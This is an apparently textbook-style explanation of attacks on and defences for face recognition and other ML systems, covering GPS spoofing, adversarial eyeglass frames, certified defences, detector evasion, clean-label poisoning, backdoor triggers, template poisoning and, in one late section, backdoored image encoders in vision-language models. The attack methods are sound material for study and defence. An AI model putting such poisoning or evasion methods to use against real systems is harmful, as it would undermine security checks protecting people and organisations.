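Spoofing works on any system that treats a sensor's reading as true. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false signal with slightly different timing changes the calculated position, even though the receiver's arithmetic is correct.

In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), Bhatti and Humphreys demonstrated a GPS attack on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. Their false signals made the yacht appear to drift off course, and correcting the apparent drift steered it away from its real course.

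A ship can compare its satellite position with one calculated from its compass and speed. If an attacker falsifies only one of these measurements, the two positions will disagree. But ocean currents also cause disagreement, so an alarm based on this comparison has to tolerate some. If it allows for a current of one metre per second, an attacker who moves the false position no faster than that could lead the ship 3.6 kilometres off course in an hour without setting it off. Bhatti and Humphreys found that an attacker could disguise the deception as the effect of slowly changing currents.

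Face recognition systems can use cross-checks in the same way. A depth sensor can reveal that the colour camera is pointed at a flat photograph, and a phone's motion sensor should register movement whenever the whole scene shifts in the video. Such checks are most useful when the attacker cannot manipulate all the sensors at once. If the readings all pass through the same compromised phone, she may be able to replace them with fake data that are consistent with each other.

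### Would a liveness check stop the printed frames?

The eyeglass frames of 2016 fall under the ISO definition of a presentation attack, which covers any artefact that someone presents to a sensor to interfere with the system's policy. Most liveness checks test for a false face, but the wearer's face is real. It has the right depth, blinks, and turns when prompted. Cross-checking sensors does not help either, because a depth sensor and a colour camera both correctly record a living person in glasses.

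A texture check has the best chance, because printed paper differs from skin and from ordinary plastic frames. But the frames covered only a small part of the picture, and a detector that flagged everything around the eyes would reject many people who wear glasses. NIST's results show that software can pick out an object on a living face when developers prepare for it. In the evasion test, the best detectors missed none of 1,209 pictures of people in protective face masks while rejecting 1 per cent of genuine pictures. Such masks cover much more of the face than glasses do, and a system can require everyone to take them off.

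Published tests do not settle whether liveness checks catch printed frames. NIST disclosed only three of its nine attack types, and printed frames are not among those three. The closest evidence is the claim by Wei and colleagues about 3D-printed textures, which comes without success rates. A proper test would compare the same people in printed frames, in ordinary glasses and without glasses, and would record the liveness decision separately from the identity match.

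Until someone runs such a test, an operator can't assume that the check adds much protection. Suppose a pair of frames impersonates an employee in half of all attempts, and the liveness check rejects 3 per cent of genuine users. If the check treats the wearer like any other living person, the attack still succeeds in 48.5 per cent of attempts (0.5 × 0.97).

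## Making a model resist manipulated inputs

Since liveness checks may not stop printed frames, the recognition model itself has to give the right answer when the picture contains a pattern designed to mislead it. Developers can train the model on attacks, average its answers over copies of the picture with random noise added, cover parts of the picture, or try to detect and clean manipulated inputs before they reach the model.

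### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low loss on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximization inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimization outside them is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, the iterated attack described earlier. They attack a batch of pictures using the model's current parameters, keep the correct labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Because each update changes the parameters, they have to calculate new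 attacks for the next batch. With a seven-step attack, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

A linear scorer shows how adversarial training changes a model. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other. Ordinary training gives this pixel some weight because it helps a little. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can shift its average to that of the other class, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero. Many such pixels together can make a good classifier, so a model that stops using them usually loses accuracy on ordinary pictures.

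RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by how many pictures they still classify correctly under attack. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. An ordinary network classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained scored 87.14 per cent on unaltered pictures and 44.04 per cent under attack. In April 2026 the top-ranked network, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, scored 93.68 and 73.71 per cent, so it still misclassified more than a quarter of the pictures under attack. The newest entries dated from 2024, so later networks may do better.

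The gap of about one percentage point in these figures probably understates how much ordinary accuracy the best defended network gives up, because the ordinary network on the list is a smaller design and far from the best available. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with stronger ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 99.50 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the ten most robust models averaged 93.65 per cent, which means almost thirteen times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4 levels, 30 robust models averaged 73.12 per cent on unaltered pictures and 46.69 per cent under attack. Ordinarily trained networks of the same designs scored 8.52 points higher on unaltered pictures.

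### Testing the defences on the eyeglass frames

These scores only measure resistance to faint changes across the whole picture. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether the same defences stop the eyeglass frames of 2016. They adapted the face recognition network that Sharif and colleagues had started from, training it to recognise ten celebrities with 300 to 500 photographs each. Without any defence, it correctly identified 98.94 per cent of 470 test photographs.

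The researchers then pasted frames of the original shape into the photographs, rather than having people wear printed ones. They calculated the frames' colours with full knowledge of each network, in up to 300 steps, and counted any wrong name as a success for the attacker.

Standard adversarial training gave disappointing results. The researchers tried limits of 4 and 8 brightness levels, but training made no progress at 16. The best version, with a limit of 8, correctly identified fewer than 40 per cent of the photographs under strong attacks. Even without any frames, it correctly identified fewer than 70 per cent, so the defence itself caused many errors. A schedule that started with a limit of 4 and repeatedly doubled it preserved more of the ordinary accuracy but made the model much less resistant to the frames.

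Wu and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer. Accuracy fell below 20 per cent even under fairly weak attacks and was often nearly zero under strong ones.

The evidence suggests that the networks had learned resistance, but to the wrong kind of attack. When the researchers used a twenty-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, the undefended network misidentified every photograph. A network trained on the gradual schedule up to a limit of 16 still identified 73.62 per cent correctly. Training had worked against the faint, picture-wide changes it used, but the frames change a few pixels by a large amount.

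### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues noticed that attacks with glasses, stickers and patches all cover part of the picture. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion must keep the covered area small but can choose its place and shape. The researchers therefore trained networks on a simple stand-in for all such attacks, a rectangle with a calculated pattern.

For each training photograph, the computer slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture to find the position where it raises the loss most. It then fixes the rectangle there and runs the iterated attack inside it, with a limit so high that the pattern can be almost anything. The network is trained on the altered photograph, labelled with the correct name. For faces, the rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about a tenth of the picture. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, so the developer does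 not have to guess whom an attacker might want to impersonate.

The table shows how well the defences resisted square patches designed to work on many faces. Each percentage is the share of photographs identified correctly.

| Defence | No patch | 5% of picture | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Adversarial training, gradual schedule | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
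| Randomized smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Training on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% | 24.19% |

Both older defences did worse than no defence against patches covering 5 or 10 per cent of the picture. Training on rectangles worked very well against patches up to about twice the area used in training, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. On traffic signs, it raised accuracy against stop-sign stickers from 25 to 90.5 per cent, but reduced accuracy on the full set of unaltered signs from 98.69 to 92.51 per cent.

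Models trained with the new method also resisted the eyeglass frames far better than models trained with either older method. In their later study of five face recognition systems, Tong and colleagues retrained a VGGFace network this way, and it correctly identified more than 70 per cent of photographs with the frames. The same attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against the ordinary version of the network.

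The protection depended heavily on the network and the attack. After retraining, patterned face masks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against four of the five systems. Against the fifth, FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100 to 24 per cent, but FaceNet remained considerably more vulnerable to frames and stickers. Two of the defence's three designers, Tong and Vorobeychik, took part in this second study, so its negative findings did not come from a rival group.

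Rectangle training gave the face network no protection against faint changes to the whole picture. When those changes were limited to 4 levels, the retrained network identified 1.06 per cent of photographs correctly and the undefended one 1.70 per cent. A developer who also fears that attackers will inject data behind the camera therefore needs an additional defence.

All these tests were digital, but Wu and colleagues expected the defence to do at least as well against printed objects, because physical attacks are harder to carry out.

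### A certificate from random noise

A test can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Randomized smoothing provides such a proof for changes of limited Euclidean length. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer usually trains f on noisy pictures too, so it can still recognise them.

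Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the answer. If f gives the most common class with probability p₁ under noise, and the runner-up with probability p₂, the certified radius is:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the radius is:

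R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and changing the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the two classes and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If 90 per cent of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The correct class wins the vote until the centre has moved that far. With any other boundary, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far.

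The guarantee covers changes to any pixels, as long as their total Euclidean length stays below R. The eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5 per cent of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, change about 9,800 of its values. If each value changes by 0.3, the length is:

√(9,800 × 0.3²) = 0.3 × 99 ≈ 30

This is more than 46 times the certified radius of 0.64. Within that radius, the attacker could change each of those values by only about 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255. The certificate covers glasses whose colours barely differ from the original picture, which would not help the attacker.

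More confident answers would not close the gap, because the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per picture. Even if the model gave the same answer for all 1,000, the sample would support a radius of only about 1.2 at 99.9 per cent confidence. Reaching 30 with the same sample would require a σ of about 12, twelve times the full range from black to white, and no face would be recognisable through that much noise.

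The certificate covers only changes within the radius, so a change outside it may or may not fool the classifier. The low accuracy Wu and colleagues measured shows that the frames did fool it. Their smoothed network did much better against the kind of change the method is designed for. With σ = 0.5, it identified 71.70 per cent of photographs correctly after calculated changes of length 3, compared with 3.19 per cent for the undefended network.

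### Certificates for patches

Other certified defences assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on the length of the change. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls every pixel inside one square, can place the square anywhere, and knows everything about the defence. The defender needs only an upper estimate of the square's size.

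PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with blank masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels takes up about 2 per cent of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and its left edge can be in any of 193 positions. With six masks per row, each mask must hide the patch in up to 33 of those positions, so it must be 64 pixels wide. A grid of 36 such masks covers every possible location, and each mask hides about 8 per cent of the picture.

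In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. For an ordinary picture of a dog, the process usually ends here, since one mask rarely hides enough of the dog to change the label.

If the answers disagree, PatchCleanser checks each answer that differs from the most common one. It keeps the mask that produced that answer and adds each mask in the set, in turn, as a second one. If the answer stays the same with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise it tries the next differing answer. If none passes, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

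To certify a test picture, the developer checks whether the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask hides it completely. With that mask applied, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier labels it correctly whichever second mask the defence adds. A unanimous first round must therefore be correct. If the first round is split, a wrong answer in the minority fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The correct answer passes the second round if it is in the minority, and wins by default if it is the most common.

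On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 62.1 per cent against a square covering 2 per cent of the picture. The best earlier certified defences classified only about 55 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, because they required special network designs that take in small areas of the picture at a time, whereas PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. The 62.1 per cent is an estimate from labelled test pictures. Certification requires the correct label, so an operator cannot use it to check whether the answer for a new picture is safe.

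Xiang and colleagues also analysed attackers who use any rectangle of a given area, or two patches at once. Even with these extensions, PatchCleanser is not a ready defence against glasses. A mask that hides a whole pair of frames also hides the eyes, yet certification requires the network to recognise the face under every pair of such masks. Wu and colleagues observed that their rectangles often ended up over the eyes or upper lip, which made faces harder even for people to recognise. A developer worried only about glasses could cover the eye region in every picture instead of searching for the patch, but the network would then have to identify people from the rest of the face.

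Masking is also slow, since the second round multiplies the number of classifier runs. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round in which the masks overlap so that every possible patch location lies under k of them. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. The paper reports up to 13.4 per cent higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser for rectangular patches of known size. But if an attacker can make exactly k of the masked pictures that don't fully cover the patch produce the same wrong label, two labels qualify, and there is no second round to choose between them.

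Other successors keep both of PatchCleanser's rounds. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several correct labels. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) changes only the classifier's training, which uses masked pictures. A classifier that is more accurate on masked pictures can pass the certification check on more pictures, and the proof still holds because the check and the voting procedure stay the same.

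### Why detectors and filters failed

Many researchers have tried to stop manipulated inputs before they reach the model. Some use a detector, usually a second classifier, to flag suspicious pictures. Others use input cleaning, which alters every picture, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rounding its pixel values, to try to destroy the perturbation.

Detecting a manipulated input is useful only if the system can act on the alarm. A door lock can refuse entry and call a guard, but a driverless car still has to interpret the sign. Xiang and colleagues also note that an attacker may deliberately trigger alarms until the system stops giving answers.

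The larger problem is that early tests often used attacks calculated without the defence in mind. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods with attacks that took the detector into account. If a detector outputs a score d that is high for suspicious pictures, the attacker can include it in her own calculation:

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + λ · d(x + δ)

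The constant λ sets how much avoiding detection matters relative to fooling the model. If the detector is also a neural network, it has a gradient, so the attacker can fool both networks with the same method.

Cleaning steps often looked effective because they left the attack without a usable gradient. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. Brightness values of 107, 108 and 109 all become 96. A tiny change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the iterated attack stops. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 108 to 113, the filter turns it into 128, amplifying her change of 5 levels to 32.

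She can find such changes by running the real filter when she calculates the model's output, and assuming that it leaves pixels unchanged when she calculates the gradient. If the filter is random, she can average the gradient over many runs. Sharif and colleagues had used a similar trick in 2016, when they replaced the face detector's yes-or-no decisions with smooth curves.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

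RobustBench warns that defences based on randomness or an internal optimisation loop often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust, and its maintainers accept adaptive attacks from others to supplement the standard test. The accuracy of one listed defence, which changes how the network's units switch on, fell from 18.50 per cent under the standard test to 7.40 per cent under an attack that included a gradient-free search. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers added adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from.

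### What a sound test requires

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and targets the complete system, including any filter, detector or vote. For instance, Mahmood Sharif's 2019 thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, proposes a group of classifiers trained to make different mistakes on adversarial examples, so that no wrong answer gets enough votes, and reports good resistance in face recognition. An adaptive attack on this defence would calculate one perturbation against all the classifiers together, aiming to get enough votes for a wrong answer.

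The attack also has to run for long enough. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network correctly classified 57.5 per cent of stop signs with adversarial stickers after ten attack steps, but only 42.5 per cent after a thousand. Testers can check whether an attack has stalled by removing the limit on how much it can change the picture. An attacker who can turn every picture grey should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, so if accuracy stays higher, the attack is not working properly.

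Testers need several kinds of attack, because one kind can miss weaknesses that another finds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested one ImageNet network at a limit of 4 levels and measured 48.4 per cent accuracy under an iterated attack but 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Gradient-free searches and attacks computed on substitute models can also reveal that a model's gradient is hidden. If they succeed where an attack with full knowledge of the model fails, the testers probably built the full-knowledge attack badly.

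Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on a model's resistance. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent on RobustBench's standard CIFAR-10 test, which would have put it in first place. An attack that worked around its added component reduced the score to 73.10 per cent, and MeanSparse now ranks second.

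## How poisoned training data changes a model

The defences described so far assume that no one has tampered with the training data. An attacker who can add examples to the training set does not have to search the finished model for weaknesses, because training on those examples can create one.

### An attack with training inside it

Let D be the honest training examples and P the examples that the attacker adds. Training fits the parameters to both:

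θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all examples in D and P

The attacker looks for the examples that produce the model she wants:

minimise over P: A(θ*(P))

A is a number that falls as the trained model gets closer to the attacker's goal. If she wants the model to label one photograph t, A is the model's loss on that photograph for that label. If she wants the model to fail in general, A is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The problem is nested because each choice of P requires its own training run. In adversarial training, the attacker's calculation is instead nested inside the developer's.

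The effect is visible in a very simple classifier that sorts numbers into two classes and puts its boundary midway between the class means. The first class has 90 examples with a mean of 0 and the second has a mean of 10, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker adds ten examples at 30 and labels them as the first class. The mean of that class moves to (90 × 0 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 3, and the boundary moves to (3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5. The classifier now puts an input at 6 in the first class instead of the second.

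Training here is a short formula, so the attacker can calculate exactly how many examples she needs. To get the boundary past 6, she has to raise the first mean above 2. Seven examples at 30 do this (210 / 97 ≈ 2.16), but six do not (180 / 96 ≈ 1.88).

A neural network has no such formula. To find out what a set of poisoned examples does, the attacker has to train a network on it, and if that takes a day, trying 1,000 sets takes almost three years. She could follow a gradient instead, but she would need to calculate how changing an example changes the final parameters, which is hard because training takes thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. The search can also stop at a mediocre solution, and she usually does not know D. Successful attackers of neural networks therefore tend to avoid the full problem and guess how training on a certain kind of example will change the network.

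### Making a model worse in general

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) tackles the nested problem directly for an older kind of classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, subject to a penalty for examples inside the gap or on the wrong side. Examples on the correct side and well clear of the gap have no effect on the boundary. As long as the same examples determine the boundary, it moves smoothly when one of them moves, and the paper derives a formula for the rate.

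The attack starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. The computer calculates which small change to this example would most increase the loss on a separate validation set, makes the change, and retrains the classifier. It repeats these steps until the loss stops rising noticeably. The method finds an effective poisoned example, but not necessarily the most effective one.

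The researchers tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present in detail, one poisoned image raised the classifier's error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The lower range already includes the effect of mislabelling one digit, so most of the damage came from the calculated changes to the image. These changes made the image look more like the digit on its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" became straighter.

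One image in about a hundred is a large share of a training set by modern standards, and results varied widely between runs. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that the attacker could use similar data of her own instead.

### One wrong answer from correctly labelled pictures

A general loss of accuracy is easy to notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) instead describes an attack intended to change a model's answer for a single input and leave its other answers unchanged. The attack uses clean-label poisoning, in which an honest annotator supplies the labels.

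A correctly labelled example can still poison a model. Suppose the second class in the toy classifier also has 90 examples. If the attacker adds ten examples at 30 and an annotator correctly assigns them to the second class, its mean rises from 10 to 12 and the boundary moves from 5 to 6. An input at 5.5 then moves from the second class to the first.

For neural networks, Shafahi and colleagues used a method called feature collision. The attacker picks a target picture t, say a fish that she wants the finished model to call a dog, and a base picture b, an ordinary photograph of a dog. She then calculates the poison p:

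p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the network calculates just before its final layer. The first part of the sum moves the poison's list towards the fish's. The second part keeps the poison looking like the dog, and β sets how much that matters. Both parts can be small at once for the same reason that adversarial examples exist. When the model is trained to label the poison a dog, the boundary moves, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side as well. The attacker doesn't have to solve the nested problem, because she only needs the poison and the fish to produce similar numbers just before the final layer.

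In the first experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network that others had trained, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target, and it always worked. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the test pictures, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

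The attack succeeded every time in this setting because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100 per cent success rate is not generally possible.

Retraining all the layers of a smaller network made the attack much harder. The early layers adapted to the poison and moved its list of numbers back among those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was. With about 50 poisoned pictures and a technique to counter this, the attack succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time.

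The attacker also has to know the network that calculates f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the network, but treats differences between networks as an obstacle. The paper's method calculates the poison against several substitute networks at once. But the attacker needs no access at inference, so the target can be someone else's photograph, taken at a staffed desk where nobody could wear anything strange.

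### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Feature collision fixes the target in advance. A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. In its simplest form, she takes pictures of many things or people, adds the trigger to each, and labels them all with her target t. Training on honest and poisoned pictures then minimises one sum:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over honest examples + Σ ℓ(f_θ(x′), t) over poisoned examples

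The two parts of the loss hardly conflict, because all the poisoned pictures x′ contain the trigger and none of the clean pictures x do. A large network has enough parameters to make both parts small. It learns the ordinary task from the clean pictures and the rule "trigger means t" from the poisoned ones.

A developer normally checks a model on test pictures held back from training. If two out of 10,000 happen to contain the trigger, even a backdoor that never fails adds only two errors. That lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, far less than it varies between training runs. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because the trigger would be equally rare in it.

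*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that anyone who pays another firm to train a model, or starts from a model that someone else has trained, may receive one with a backdoor. Its backdoored networks did as well as the best available ones on the user's own training and validation images, but misbehaved on inputs that the attacker had chosen. The experiments covered handwritten digits and then more realistic tasks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of these networks, whose trigger was a digital yellow square, also misread a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

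### A pair of glasses as the trigger

*BadNets* gave the attacker control of the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the attacker could only add a few images with labels of her choice, and did not know the network or the rest of the training data. The paper's example is an insider at a firm building a face recognition system for its doors.

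They trained a network to identify 1,283 people, using about 600,000 images taken from online videos. For the trigger, they chose a picture of purple sunglasses from the internet, pasted it onto photographs of random people, and labelled every photograph with the target's name. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target a probability above 0.85, the threshold Sharif and colleagues had used for their ten-person network in 2016.

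A network trained with 57 poisoned images classified about 90 per cent of new photographs with the sunglasses as the target. Poisoned networks classified between 97.5 and 98 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 97.83 per cent for a clean network. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor, so a tester who suspected a backdoor and tried a few pairs from a shop would probably not have found it.

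The attack was harder than it looks from the poison's share of the whole training set, which was 57 images in 600,000, or fewer than one in 10,000. Each person has about 470 images on average, so the poison would make up about 11 per cent of the pictures with a typical target's name. Someone who looked through those pictures would soon find strangers in sunglasses.

Chen and colleagues tried to make such a review harder by blending the glasses into the training pictures at only 20 per cent strength, so that people would hardly notice them. The attacker would wear the glasses normally when facing the trained system. With 57 poisoned images, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. A large pair of black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25 per cent of the time with the same number, and needed roughly ten times as many to match the sunglasses. The researchers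 suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Even with fainter glasses, a reviewer could still notice that the face in the picture does not belong to the person on the label.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), a study of defences, reproduced the sunglasses backdoor on the same collection of faces. The poisoned network classified 97.8 per cent of clean images correctly, and the backdoor worked every time.

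An attacker needs even less poisoned data to make a backdoor that responds to only one face. The researchers labelled five slightly noisy copies of a single photograph with another person's name. In ten repetitions, the network always gave that name to the original photograph and to new noisy copies of it. These copies differed from the original much less than two photographs of the same person normally do, so the test does not show that the network would accept the person in front of a camera.

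### From pasted glasses to real ones

To test real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses, from five angles each. Each friend then tried to use the backdoor on a network whose training set they had poisoned with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same pair, plus up to 180 edited pictures. The network had therefore never processed that friend's face.

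After 40 poisoned images, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph of them wearing the sunglasses. The other three still failed in at least one photograph after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although after 80 poisoned images each friend passed in at least one of five photographs. These results show that a real pair of glasses can work, but five photographs per person are too few to show how often, because one photograph changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

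In a larger test, Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven kinds of object, and trained three network designs to recognise the volunteers. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the objects when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
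| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings also reduced the networks' accuracy on clean pictures, to as low as 63 per cent. The researchers traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, since face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle. When they used an editing program to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69 to 99 per cent. Sunglasses moved off the face worked only 81 per cent of the time. Glasses therefore suit a backdoor, much as they suited the 2016 attack, because people expect to see them on the part of the face that the network relies on most.

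Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25 per cent of the training data, far more than the tiny share in the earlier study. Much of the difference comes from the size of the training sets. Wenger and colleagues had only about 430 clean pictures, so their percentages mean roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues used between 20 and 200 for their real glasses. The number of poisoned pictures may be more useful to a developer than their percentage, although two studies with different networks and people are not enough to establish this.

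In a second experiment, the attacker controlled a smaller share of the training data. The researchers mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures, let the attacker poison only the volunteers' pictures, and chose a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still worked every time, but white tape worked only 68 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that a network trained on pasted sunglasses or bandanas responded to real ones, so an attacker would not need to photograph anyone wearing them. Chen and colleagues had needed some real photographs, possibly because their pasted glasses were so faint.

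In this larger study, the people who tested the backdoor were the same ten whose poisoned photographs the network had trained on, though the test used different pictures. The evidence that a stranger can put on the glasses and use the backdoor therefore comes mainly from the five friends and from edited images.

### Backdoor glasses and the frames of 2016

Both attacks end with somebody in front of a camera wearing glasses, but the attacker has to do very different things beforehand.

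| | Printed frames of 2016 | Glasses as a backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What she must control | Her own appearance | Some training pictures and their labels, and her own appearance |
| What she must know | The network's internals, or its scores for many queries | Neither the network nor the honest training data |
| What she must prepare | A pattern calculated for one wearer and one goal, then printed | Tens or hundreds of poisoned pictures, and a pair of ordinary glasses |
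| Who can wear the glasses | The person she calculated them for | In principle, anyone |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the last two rows. Their attack uses glasses that can come from a shop, so a guard would see nothing odd, and the attacker can lend them to an accomplice. A liveness check is also unlikely to flag the wearer, because it would see a living person in real glasses.

The backdoor is less flexible than the 2016 attack, in which the attacker could wait for the finished system and calculate a new pattern whenever she wanted a different target. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must act and choose her target before training, possibly months before she uses it. If the developer discards her pictures or trains the next version on other data, her work is lost, and she may not find out until she tries to use the backdoor. An operator can stop both attacks by having people take off their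 glasses.

The experiments do not show which attack works better in person, because success varied widely between people in both.

### Models that output an embedding

The backdoor experiments on face recognition all used networks that choose from a fixed list of people, so the attacker could label her poisoned pictures with the target's name. An office lock that compares embeddings may use a model trained without any photographs of the employees, in which case she has no such label to use. A backdoor in that kind of model has to alter the embedding itself.

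Recent work on vision-language models, whose image encoders also turn a picture into a list of numbers, suggests that this is possible. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and Zhang (2025), who poisoned an image encoder so that any picture with the trigger produced a representation of the attacker's choice. The language model behind the encoder then wrote about what the attacker had chosen instead of what the picture showed. Xu and colleagues (2024) used no trigger, but poisoned a model so that it gave pictures of one concept the representation of another and wrote about that other concept instead.

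Researchers have adapted the idea to the designs in use today with these attacks. The survey does not give the attacks' success rates or the number of poisoned images used, so developers cannot determine from it whether a few dozen images would be enough against a current encoder, as they were against the face recognition networks of 2017.

### Poisoning a stored face

The attacker can also poison what the lock stores about a user, without changing the network. Faces look different with age, beards and lighting, so some systems add new pictures to a user's template, the set of embeddings they compare her face with. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reported that Apple's Face ID added a picture of sufficient quality after a successful match, while Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before updating the template.

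Updating changes the rule that decides whom the system accepts, but not the network's parameters. That rule now depends on data from the person at the camera.

Suppose a lock reduces each face to one number and accepts anyone within 5 of the average of the user's stored samples. The user has ten samples at 0, and the attacker's face is at 8, so the lock rejects her. She disguises herself so that her face measures 5, the highest number the lock accepts, and the lock adds it to the stored samples. The average rises by 5/11 to 0.45, and the lock now accepts faces up to 5.45. Her next disguise measures 5.45 and raises the average by another 5/12. After nine disguises the average is 3.09, and her undisguised face is only 4.91 away, so the lock opens for her from then on. It still opens for the user, who is 3.09 away and notices nothing.

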